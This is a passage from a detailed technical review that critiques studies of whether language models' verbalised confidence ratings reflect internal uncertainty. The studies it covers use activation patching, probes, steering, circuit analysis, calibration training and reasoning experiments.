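| Final colon | Moves the rating, most in layers 30–35 | Almost full recovery after layer 30 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |

Restoring the newline's activation in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the next token. Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers excluded that position because its activations also represent the answer itself.

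Kumaran and colleagues take the order of the layers as evidence that the network forms its confidence at the newline and later moves it to the final colon. The order is weak evidence by itself, because a layer can use information from earlier tokens only if lower layers computed it. Anything at the newline that affects the rating, including a plain record of the answer, therefore has to act before the final colon's last layers. The newline has an effect while its neighbor has none, and this difference is more informative than the order.

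Steering at the final colon could work merely by raising the probability of the word "Almost" directly. That is less plausible for steering at the newline, which comes more than a hundred tokens earlier in this prompt. The pattern also held when the model gave a number from 0 to 100, and in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, although steering had less effect there.

### Swapping activations between questions

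Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the newline carries a confidence level or only the content of the answer, which the model would then evaluate at the final colon. They replaced the newline's activation for one question with that from another. Suppose the model rates "Andorra" as "Almost certain", and the researcher inserts the newline activation from a question whose answer it rated "No chance". If the newline carries a confidence level, the rating should fall, although the text still contains the original question and answer.

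The experiment used 400 recipients with high ratings and 400 with low ones, and matched donors to recipients by question and answer length. Activations from low-rated answers lowered the ratings of high-rated ones, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-rated ones. Both shifts peaked in layer 26 and were larger than the disruption from swapping activations between answers with similar ratings.

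So the newline carries information that correlates with the donor's confidence and affects the recipient's rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this information is confidence itself, but their control does not rule out other content that correlates with confidence. Low-rated answers may share other features, such as obscure names. If the newline encoded only the name's obscurity, and the model converted that into a low rating at later tokens, transplanting the newline would have the same effect. Swaps between two highly rated answers would still do little, because neither name would be obscure.

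A stricter version of the experiment would use donors and recipients that get the same confidence from an outside model but that Gemma rates differently, one high and the other low. If the swap still changed Gemma's rating, the newline would carry information that the outside model had not extracted from the text.

### The position that generates the answer

A first-order readout would use the activations at the colon before the answer, because they produce the probabilities for the first answer token. If the stated confidence came from these activations, replacing them with an average should have disrupted it, but it did not. A linear probe also predicted the rating much less accurately from this colon than from the newline.

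The failed recovery in the patching test is weaker evidence. The activations at the colon before "Andorra" affect the probability of every possible first token. With the answer hidden, later positions would have no information about which of these probabilities to use, so restoring the activations could not help even if the network normally used them. These activations also give probabilities only for the first token, since those of "or" and "ra" come from later positions, inside the answer. The result therefore counts against a readout of the first token's probability from the position where the network computed it, but does not rule out other routes.

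### What 10%, 38% and 75% measure

Kumaran and colleagues also tested how well token probabilities explain the variation in ratings. They used R², the share of the variance that a linear model predicts on questions it was not fitted to. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores about 0. For each answer, they computed six measures from the log probabilities of its tokens.

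| Measure | R² for the rating |
|---|---|
| Lowest log probability | .101 |
| Average | .084 |
| First token | .070 |
| Variance across tokens | .051 |
| Last token | .039 |
| Highest log probability | .025 |
| All six together | .100 |

Adding the newline's activations to all six token measures raised R² by up to .38, to a total of about .48. The increase peaked around layer 40.

The paper also gives an R² of about .75 for the newline, which is the total the activations predict, with nothing subtracted for token probabilities. Overlap with the token measures can account for no more than about .10 of the gap between .38 and .75. Most of the rest probably comes from how the researchers fitted the regressions. Both analyses used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, but the researchers fixed the penalty at 1 for the first and tuned it for the second. With thousands of activations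 and 3,000 questions, a penalty that is too weak lets the regression fit noise, which lowers its score on new questions.

The link between token probabilities and ratings is weak even when both come from the same run. In the main comparison, the token measures came from the run that generated the answers, while the ratings and activations came from a later run with a differently ordered prompt. Ratings from the two runs correlated at only .63, so measures from the first run should predict the later ratings less well. But average log probability explained only 4.9% of the variance in ratings from its own run, even less than it explained in the later ratings.

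There are two better reasons to be cautious about calling the extra 38% a separate evaluation. First, all six measures describe one exact string, so a readout of the total probability of all the answer's wordings would appear in the 38% as something beyond token probability. Second, the activations also represent the topic and the names in the question, so they would predict ratings based only on the topic very well, and nearly all of that predictive power would count as unique to the activations.

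Despite the extra information, the ratings were slightly worse than average log probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC .71 versus .75). Kumaran and colleagues measured a difference between the ratings and token probability, which does not by itself show that the ratings are, as they describe them, a sophisticated self-evaluation.

### Blocking attention

To trace how information reaches the final colon, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention so that one position could not retrieve information from another. They used the long prompt with ten phrases and a short one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 right after the newline. The table shows how often the model's first token changed.

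| Blocked route | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | about 10% |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| Final colon to the newline | about 21% | no effect |
| Newline to the answer | about 20% | |
| All later tokens to the newline | | 20% |
| All later tokens to the answer | | 70% |
| All later tokens except the newline to the answer | | 40% |

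In the short prompt, the newline gathers information from the answer in layers 22 to 28, and the final colon retrieves information from the newline in layers 30 to 36. The effect is modest, since only about 21% of the ratings changed without this route, 11 percentage points more than in the control. The measure also treats a change from 8 to 7 the same as a change from 9 to 1.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that, in the long prompt, the information travels from the newline to the final colon through the many tokens in between. Those tokens could also attend to the answer directly. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed, so the newline could not make up for the lost routes. When no later token could attend to the newline, 80% of the ratings stayed the same.

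This weakens the claim that the blocking experiments rule out just-in-time computation. The experiments make it unlikely that the model computes its confidence at the final colon by attending directly to the question and answer. But the tokens of the confidence instructions come after the request has begun, and they can attend to the answer. If the model evaluates the answer at those tokens and retrieves the result at the final colon, it still computes its confidence on request, only at slightly earlier positions than Kumaran and colleagues examined. They also warn that information may pass between positions before the blocked layers, so a null result should be interpreted with caution.

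Results were mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. Restoring or swapping the activation at the newline affected the model's ratings, but replacing it with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the next token. Information about the rating built up over the written reasoning and was about as strong at the end of the reasoning as at the newline. The newline seems to be one of several places in this model where the rating can get its information.

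### Early computation and inference

The strongest evidence for cached retrieval is that activations at the newline affect the confidence rating, even though the request for a rating comes later. It is less clear whether the model would make the same evaluation in an ordinary conversation. The prompt opens with a sentence introducing a question and an answer that the model "previously provided", and the newline token can attend to that sentence. The sentence doesn't mention confidence, but it presents the answer for review. The prompt that first produced the answers also began with the confidence instructions. Repeating the activation swaps in a conversation with no hint of a review would show how automatic the evaluation is.

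An evaluation made early can still be an inference from cues. By the time the network processes the newline, it has the information it needs to judge that "Andorra" is a familiar name and the right kind of answer. The experiments provide evidence about when the network computes its confidence and where it stores the result. They do not compare the network with an outside observer, so they cannot show privileged access.

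### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked why the rating differs from accuracy, whereas Kumaran and colleagues looked for its source. They tested base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

The researchers first prompted a model to solve a problem, without mentioning confidence. They had the model try each question 50 times, then trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the layer 21 probe's output had a .80 correlation with actual accuracy. With a second prompt, the researchers asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it, and they trained another probe to predict that rating. The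 best R² on new questions was .55 for accuracy and .85 for stated confidence.

Each probe is a list of weights, one for each activation, so it defines a direction in activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the probes' directions stayed below .04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but fails to read this out when it states its confidence as a number.

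Perpendicular weights alone would not support that conclusion. Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, correlate at .9. If accuracy equals x₁ and stated confidence equals x₂, the probes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between these weights is zero, but the probes' predictions correlate at .9. In general, the predictions of two probes with weights u and w have a correlation of uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This equals the cosine only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

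Miao and Ungar recognize that comparing two weight vectors is not enough, so they report four further tests, which use a shared set of activations and up to ten directions for each quantity. In the test they consider the strongest evidence, they removed all ten accuracy directions, and a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R². But in the example above, removing x₁ would also leave the confidence probe perfect, because it uses only x₂.

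Two of the other tests do answer the objection. In the example, predicting stated confidence from x₁ alone would give an R² of .81, but when Miao and Ungar predicted each quantity from the other's directions, R² was at most .056. The highest correlation between any combination of the accuracy directions and any of the confidence directions was between .23 and .36 in most layers and reached at most .40. The two sets of directions therefore share only a little information.

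### Whether accuracy information is there to be read

The small overlap does not show that a readout has failed, because the two quantities also measure different things. Accuracy is averaged over 50 attempts at a question, while the stated number is a forecast the model makes without giving an answer. Neither measures the model's uncertainty about a particular answer such as "Andorra". A model could forecast badly and still give useful ratings when it has an answer to evaluate, and Gemma's ratings in that setting had an AUROC of .71.

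The accuracy probe may also be making an estimate that the model never makes. It was trained on questions with known success rates, so it could have learned to tell which kinds of problem are hard from the model's representation of the text. Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on other models' activations predicted a model's errors on MATH as accurately as probes on its own activations did. If the same is true here, the probe measures the problem's difficulty, and the model has the information needed for an estimate but no estimate to report.

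Miao and Ungar next steered the confidence rating. To build the steering vector, they added notes to the confidence prompt, such as an instruction to assume the answer was probably wrong and rate most problems below 20. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from those for ratings above 75. In Mistral-7B, steering lowered the average rating on MATH from 65% to 23% or raised it to 99%, depending on the direction. Vectors from MATH also worked on the other datasets, and vectors from base models worked in the post-trained versions.

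This direction affects how high a number the model writes, but by design it contains little information about uncertainty. Comparing ratings of the same question removes the difference between easy and hard questions, leaving mostly the difference between instructions to give low numbers and instructions to give high ones.

The final step combined the accuracy probe with steering. For each question, the probe predicted the model's chance of success, and the researchers chose the steering strength that would make the model state that number on average. ECE on MATH fell from .149 to .037 in Llama, from .351 to .033 in Mistral and from .360 to .107 in Qwen. This shows that the activations contain enough information for a good estimate. But the probe makes the estimate and steering makes the model write it, so the result is not evidence that the model can read out its own accuracy.

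### The reasoning contamination effect

Miao and Ungar also compared directions computed by subtracting average activations, which requires no fitted weights. The confidence direction is the average activation for questions where the model rated its confidence high minus the average for those where it rated its confidence low. The accuracy direction is the average for questions the model usually gets right minus the average for those it usually gets wrong. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to +.26 in layer 21. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the cosine was negative in all layers and reached −.63 in layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that effort on a hard problem registers as engagement and inflates confidence.

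Reasoning could not have contaminated the activations, because they come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The joint prompt also asks for the rating before the solution. At most, the request to solve the problem changed how the network represented it.

The negative cosine may also partly reflect which questions received high ratings. If the joint prompt led a model to give higher ratings to problems it usually fails, the highly rated group and the low-accuracy group would share many questions. Subtracting the group averages would then give opposed directions even if the model had no separate representation of confidence. Comparing groups matched for accuracy would remove this overlap. To test whether reasoning itself does harm, researchers would need to ask for the rating after the solution and read the activations there.

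### Components that push the number up

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from PopQA, MMLU and Natural Questions, then asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 99 in a second turn. They measured the rating internally as the average logit for six high numbers, such as 80 and 90, minus the average logit for six low ones.

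For each wrong answer, they replaced the model's reply with the true answer and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the preference for high numbers. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. In both models, keeping only the top 3,000 connections, fewer than 1% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

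The most important components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the top ten components on PopQA also ranked in the top ten on both other datasets. Zhao and colleagues infer that overconfidence comes from a stable mechanism in each model rather than from a particular kind of question.

A control experiment suggests why the true answer lowered confidence. Zhao and colleagues tried four substitutes in Qwen. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect".

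| Substitute | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another form of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by a similar amount, so the change did not depend on truth. In these cases, the model was confident in its own answer and much less confident in any other. Zhao and colleagues see this as a mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its uncertainty about the facts. They also see it as support for Seo and colleagues' finding that confidence hardly depends on the answer.

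The results fit neither claim well. The ratings fall sharply when the answer changes, so they do depend on it, and a readout of the model's own probabilities would produce the same pattern. If the model has wrongly learned that Feilden was an architect and gives "architect" a high probability, it must give lower ones to "priest", "board game" and the correct answer, "politician". When the model's answer is wrong, ratings that don't favor the correct answer show that the model has learned something false, or at least favors its own reply, but they don't show that the ratings are independent of internal uncertainty.

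The main result also uses only selected cases. For other wrong answers, the true answer raised confidence, and a search based on those cases found ten top components, none of which were in the first top ten. The components in the main result therefore explain one kind of response, not stated confidence as a whole.

Zhao and colleagues also cite a comparison with fact retrieval as evidence of a mismatch. They ran the same search for the components that produce the answer, and only about three of the top ten matched those found for confidence. But writing "90" and retrieving "architect" are different tasks, so one would expect them to use different late components even if the first drew on information from the second.

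### Better ratings or only lower ones

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the top ten components at the position that produces the rating, either by replacing the components' outputs with averages or by subtracting a vector that represents overconfidence. In Llama on PopQA, replacing the outputs reduced ECE from .570 to .018. They also report the Brier score, the mean squared error of the ratings, but no AUROC, which leaves open whether the ratings got better at separating right answers from wrong ones or just got lower.

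A model that gets 20% of its answers right and states 20% confidence every time has a Brier score of .2 × .8² + .8 × .2² = .16 and an ECE of zero, although its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Llama's Brier score after the replacement was .161. If its accuracy on PopQA was near 20%, the intervention may have erased almost every difference between its ratings. A milder subtraction gave a worse ECE, .063, but a better Brier score, .146, so it probably preserved some ability to rank answers.

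Assuming Qwen's ratings were too high throughout, its accuracy equals its average rating minus its ECE. The table compares Qwen's Brier scores with those of a forecast that always equals that accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy | Constant forecast | Before intervention | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | .17 | .14 | .430 | .130 |
| Natural Questions | .21 | .16 | .485 | .159 |
| MMLU | .63 | .23 | .310 | .263 |

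With steering, Qwen's ratings were close to the constant forecast on the first two datasets and worse than it on MMLU. Almost all the improvement could therefore come from lowering the confidence ratings of models that were usually wrong. The reported results also use whichever of several steering strengths scored best on the same questions. Rescaling the ratings does as well as steering or better. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labeled examples, gave Llama an ECE of .008 on PopQA, compared with .020 for the best steering, and gave Qwen .016 on Natural Questions, compared with .103.

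The interventions are still good evidence that these components help set the level of the stated number. This finding and a smaller experiment in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) both fit the idea that models write high numbers by default. In the experiment, Qwen3-4B read short stories in which an object might be in one of several boxes. When the clues did not settle which one, the model wrongly expressed certainty in its wording in 14% of cases. The rate was 27% when it could reply "I don't know" and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

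Mazzaccara and colleagues found internal features that pushed the model toward words like "might". Tripling the 20 most important ones corrected about 94% of the errors in wording and 30 of the 82 errors in which the model should have said it didn't know, but only 1 of the 241 errors in the ratings. For the rating errors, the model gave "5" an average probability of .95, which left the features little room to change it. A signal of uncertainty can evidently change a model's wording without changing its rating. However, the uncertainty in these stories comes from the text, not from a gap in the model's memory. The model may also have written "5" because it was certain that the clues did not settle the question.

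### How far the three accounts conflict

All three main studies changed the model's stated confidence by altering activations while keeping the text the same, so stated confidence depends on the model's internal state rather than being a fixed response. The studies also suggest that its level depends partly on late processing that has little to do with whether the answer is correct. They otherwise differ in the tasks they used and the stages they examined.

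Zhao and colleagues intervened only where the model produces the rating. The components they found could raise a stored evaluation, like the one Kumaran and colleagues describe, before the model writes a number. A swap at the newline would then still change the rating, and weakening the late components would still lower it. The accounts conflict over how much information about the answer remains in the final rating. In Gemma, ratings separated right from wrong answers moderately well. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the steered ratings were barely better than giving every answer the same rating, and sometimes worse. Model size may explain this gap as well as a difference in mechanism would.

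Miao and Ungar's account only partly conflicts with cached retrieval. Their models rated a question without answering it, so there was no answer to evaluate and no newline after an answer where the evaluation could be stored. A model could fail to use information about a question's difficulty when making a forecast and still retrieve an evaluation of an answer already in its context.

The swaps at the newline are the most important evidence on direct readout because they change an internal state without changing the text, and the reported confidence changes too. It is still unclear what that state represents. It could be uncertainty about the answer, a summary of cues such as familiarity, or the readiness to commit that Kumaran found traces of at the same position in two Gemma models. A swap would transfer any of these from one question to another and move the rating in the same direction.

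## Whether training and reasoning turn the stated number into a readout

When a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors, developers can often improve it by training the model to state numbers that match its accuracy, or by letting it write out its reasoning before it gives a number. Either method can improve the number without making it a readout.

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own answers to questions about capital cities, each labeled 90%, and medieval dates, each labeled 40%. The model could learn to use an internal signal of uncertainty, which is usually stronger for dates, or it could learn that questions about dates are hard. Either would produce the same numbers on further questions about capitals and medieval dates. A rule about dates wouldn't help with questions about rivers, but an internal signal should still work. Testing the model on new kinds of question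 can therefore help distinguish the two explanations, though not conclusively, because broader cues, such as the obscurity of a name, would also carry over.

### Arithmetic lessons for GPT-3

In an early test of this kind, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 44% of one type right, every example of that type was labeled 44%, even those with wrong answers.

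They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The multi-answer questions were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% across question types, compared with 21% on the training questions. The table compares the stated number with two token-based scores: the answer's normalized probability in the untrained model, and P(True) after training on whether each answer was right. Each cell gives the Brier score, then a calibration error similar to ECE but with an equal number of answers in each bin.

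| Confidence score | Multi-answer questions | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, trained | .220 / .164 | .155 / .190 |
| Token confidence, untrained | .374 / .337 | .104 / .094 |
| P(True), trained | .337 / .384 | .117 / .071 |
| Same number every time | .341 / .311 | .153 / .085 |

The stated number did best on the multi-answer questions, but on multiplication and division it did worse than both token-based scores and no better than a constant. Its advantage on the multi-answer questions is also partly due to a weakness of token confidence. When dozens of primes are acceptable answers, a model may spread its probability over all of them, so each gets a low score although almost any would be right.

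Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had just learned simple rules, such as giving low confidence to questions with long integers. They fitted a logistic regression to the same training targets using the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the trained GPT-3 had a Brier score of .127, compared with .177 for the regression. On multi-answer questions, its lead in Brier score was negligible (.290 versus .297), although its calibration error was lower (.240 versus .312). GPT-3's Brier scores in this test differ from those in the main comparison.

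The regression was also at a disadvantage because it saw no multiplication in training and so could not learn how hard multiplication is, whereas GPT-3 may have learned this from its pretraining text. The test is therefore evidence against inference from three particular cues, but not against inference from cues in general. Training on the labels even favored such inference, because they gave the model no reason to rate a right answer above a wrong one of the same type.

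Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 learned to use features it already had. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training, and a linear projection of GPT-3's embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. They call this evidence tentative. The embeddings came from another version of GPT-3, trained to compare meanings, so a similar model could extract the features from the text alone. The training worked slightly better when they replaced confidence words with arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", which counts against habit as the source of the numbers.

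### A failed prediction and a later rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, set a confidence target for each question instead of one for each question type. Gemma 3 4B, a small post-trained model, answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The target ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the target depends on how many answers match the answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent and still get a target of 5%. The training therefore taught the model to predict its success rate rather than to report how much its answers varied.

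Before collecting any evaluation data, Cacioli registered the plan, including the result that would end the project. Cacioli predicted that training would improve the AUROC of stated confidence. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a confidence target near 95%. On 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, AUROC fell from .554 to .509 and accuracy from 57% to 50%, which met the registered condition for ending the project. This failure is weak evidence about whether a model can learn to report uncertainty, because the training examples contained almost no uncertainty.

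Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to .774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at .501. The new confidence numbers were coarse. The model wrote 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77% were right. This implies an ECE of about .18.

The improvement is unlikely to be luck, even though Cacioli changed the method after it failed and so had another chance at a favorable result. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from .132 to .203, the shuffled control did not improve, and the fault in the original plan is clear from its targets. The result is reasonable evidence that training can make this model's numbers informative about new trivia questions, but it still needs a registered replication because Cacioli used one model and one training run.

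The result is much weaker evidence about what the model learned. Cacioli compares the .774 with an AUROC of .999 for the ten-sample score, but that score also uses the answer key, so it doesn't measure anything the model could have read out. A better comparison is the .837 reached by a linear probe on the untrained model's activations. The model may have learned to state the kind of information the probe detected. However, the model got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong, and Cacioli acknowledges that it may have learned surface features of those two groups.

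Transfer to MMLU was modest, with AUROC rising from .535 to .616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which is odd after training on trivia. The reply format also changed, and Cacioli had to extract the answers with a different program, so it is hard to know how much the model itself improved.

### Rewarding the right number

Supervised training needs a target confidence for every example. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response and a confidence, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer with stated confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating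 70% gives an average reward of .49, and stating 95% gives .43.

On factual questions, this training reduced ECE from .383 to .049, while accuracy changed only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from .504 to .166. A model that always stated 35.8% confidence would have scored .23, so the trained model did more than lower its numbers to match its average accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also compared the network before and after training. In the original model, the late layers favored high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, they shifted toward low digits for many wrong answers, while the model's representations stayed largely the same. Guo and colleagues infer that training sharpened a confidence signal the pretrained model already had. This fits direct readout, but the existing signal could equally be a representation of how hard the question looks. A model that learned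 to turn apparent difficulty into a number would also need only small changes in its late layers.

### Numbers the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, describes how this limits training. Before training, fewer than 5% of responses in three open models had a stated confidence below .5, and even wrong answers mostly had high numbers.

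Training pushes a number's logit by π(u − J), where π is the probability that the model writes the number, u is the number's expected reward and J is the average reward over all the numbers it might write. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability .98 and "30%" with probability .02. Under Guo and colleagues' reward, the expected reward is −.33 for "95%" and .09 for "30%", so the push toward "30%" is .02 × (.09 + .32) = .008. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be .106, about 13 times as large. The researchers sampled eight responses to each question, and in this example all eight would contain "95%" in 85% of cases.

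They addressed this with CalibSFT, a supervised step before reinforcement learning. They had Qwen3-8B answer each math question 50 times, and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the model got 60% of its attempts right, its right answers had a target of .80 and its wrong ones .30, which average .60 over all attempts. They then chose the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. The model learned the confidence number from every example, but the reasoning and answer only from correct ones, so that it would not imitate mistakes.

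The table shows the results for math and for kinds of questions that were not in the training data, such as trivia and reading comprehension. Each value is the average over eight datasets. The reinforcement-learning method, RLCR, uses the same reward as Guo and colleagues.

| Training | Math, ECE / AUROC | Other questions, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | .344 / .719 | .469 / .657 |
| CalibSFT only | .142 / .799 | .255 / .612 |
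| Reinforcement learning only | .145 / .824 | .312 / .694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | .086 / .863 | .182 / .713 |

On the new kinds of question, CalibSFT alone nearly halved average ECE but made discrimination worse, so a transfer test that measured only average ECE would have counted it as a success. The model had learned to state lower numbers without getting better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. It stated lower numbers even on the easy math problems of GSM8K, where it got about 95% right both before and after CalibSFT, and its ECE there rose from .034 to .306.

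Reinforcement learning did improve discrimination on the new kinds of question, and starting from CalibSFT improved it further. Starting from CalibSFT also improved discrimination with four other reinforcement-learning methods. This is better evidence that something general carried over. Each AUROC compares answers within one dataset, so the model can't have gained just by recognizing that one dataset is harder than another. It could still have learned to notice difficult questions within each dataset.

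The paper claims that ordinary reinforcement learning fails to improve discrimination, but this holds less widely than its account of exploration suggests. AUROC fell during training with three methods, including RLCR, yet RLCR's AUROC on the test sets was well above the untrained model's. This is possibly because training kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which excluded the easy and impossible questions that are simplest to tell apart.

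An outside predictor should undergo the same transfer test, because an advantage for the model itself would suggest private information. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) makes this comparison. Separate assessor models and probes improved calibration on the kind of question they had trained on, but not consistently on code and factual questions. When a model was trained to state its own confidence before answering, the improvement generally carried over. However, the model and the outside predictors learned by different methods, which could also explain the model's advantage. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found little or no self-advantage when trained models predicted each other's errors. In the CalibSFT study, the same method of training a model to state its confidence first raised AUROC on new kinds of question only from .657 to .668.

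### Reasoning before the report

Written reasoning can improve stated confidence without further training. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, use this effect to compare two hypotheses. Either the model can read out a hidden belief about its own uncertainty, or it has to explore its possible answers in writing and then summarize the results. They call the second self-sampling.

They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, and controlled how much it wrote before answering. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they sampled ten answers without reasoning, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. Seven answers of "Andorra" and three of "Monaco" have an entropy of 0.61, which means more uncertainty.

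| Method | Facts, accuracy / AUROC | Math, accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | .51 / .66 | .27 / .59 |
| Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | .53 / .84 | .56 / .73 |
| Entropy of ten samples | .47 / .89 | .25 / .86 |

The results on factual questions are the most useful, because reasoning hardly changed accuracy there but made stated confidence much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Over all the questions, AUROC was .56 without reasoning and reached .88 with longer reasoning. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden uncertainty to read out and must sample its own answers.

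That conclusion is too strong, because the AUROC on factual questions was already .66 without reasoning, which is above chance. Developers also train reasoning models to think before they answer, so cutting off all the reasoning tests them in an unusual condition. And a poor stated number does not mean that the activations lack information, as the probe on Cacioli's untrained Gemma shows.

### Which parts of the reasoning matter

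*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that were not trained to reason at length. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% versus 64%) but had a lower ECE (.209 versus .246) and a higher AUROC (.721 versus .643).

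When Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at successive points in their reasoning, the reasoning models' confidence generally improved steadily, while the other models' confidence showed no consistent trend. This does not conflict with the reasoning contamination effect that Miao and Ungar describe, because they read the activations before the model had written any reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the written reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model Podolak and Verma used, and asked it again for its answer and confidence. Its accuracy barely changed unless they removed all the reasoning. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

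| Reasoning shown to the model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .042 / .782 | .195 / .749 |
| Without the explicit discussion of confidence | .063 / .763 | .187 / .718 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | .109 / .837 | .262 / .784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | .161 / .734 | .341 / .728 |
| No reasoning | .150 / .689 | .359 / .618 |

Removing the alternatives did the most damage. If the answer is "Andorra", the original reasoning might mention Monaco, reject it because it lies on the coast, consider Liechtenstein and return to Andorra. The edited version would keep only the points in favor of Andorra. The alternatives give the model something like a small sample of its possible answers, and it can lower its stated confidence if several remain plausible. When they are removed, only a one-sided case is left, and the model's confidence rises. The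 sample is imperfect, since a model may mention Monaco only to dismiss it, and each alternative depends on what the model has already written.

Removing words like "maybe" made the model overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which it did mostly by stating either 95% or 65%. Hedging words therefore seem to affect the level of stated confidence more than the ranking of the answers.

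Models without special training also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from .150 to .029 and its AUROC rose from .631 to .796. But forcing a reasoning model to keep reasoning after it had finished did not reliably help. Podolak and Verma found gains from forced reasoning, but their baseline was no reasoning. Most of the benefit may come from the first few alternatives.

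### Another reader of the same reasoning

If a model infers its confidence from its written reasoning, anyone who reads that reasoning can make the same inference. The stated number may still reflect internal uncertainty, which could have led the model to write down alternatives. But the uncertainty then affects the number through visible text, and Lindsey's grounding criterion excludes that route.

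Podolak and Verma tested this by giving DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, without the final answer or the stated confidence. The second model estimated the probability of each candidate answer, and its confidence predicted whether DeepSeek's answer was right with an AUROC of .841, compared with .851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. So the stated confidence contained little useful information that the second model could not get from the reasoning.

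The comparison somewhat favors the reader, because Podolak and Verma added the correct answer to the reader's list of candidates. If DeepSeek had considered only wrong answers, the added answer would still give the reader a plausible alternative, which could lower the reader's confidence on exactly those questions. A fairer test would not add the correct answer, would use several readers, and would check whether DeepSeek's number still helps predict its errors after accounting for the readers' estimates.

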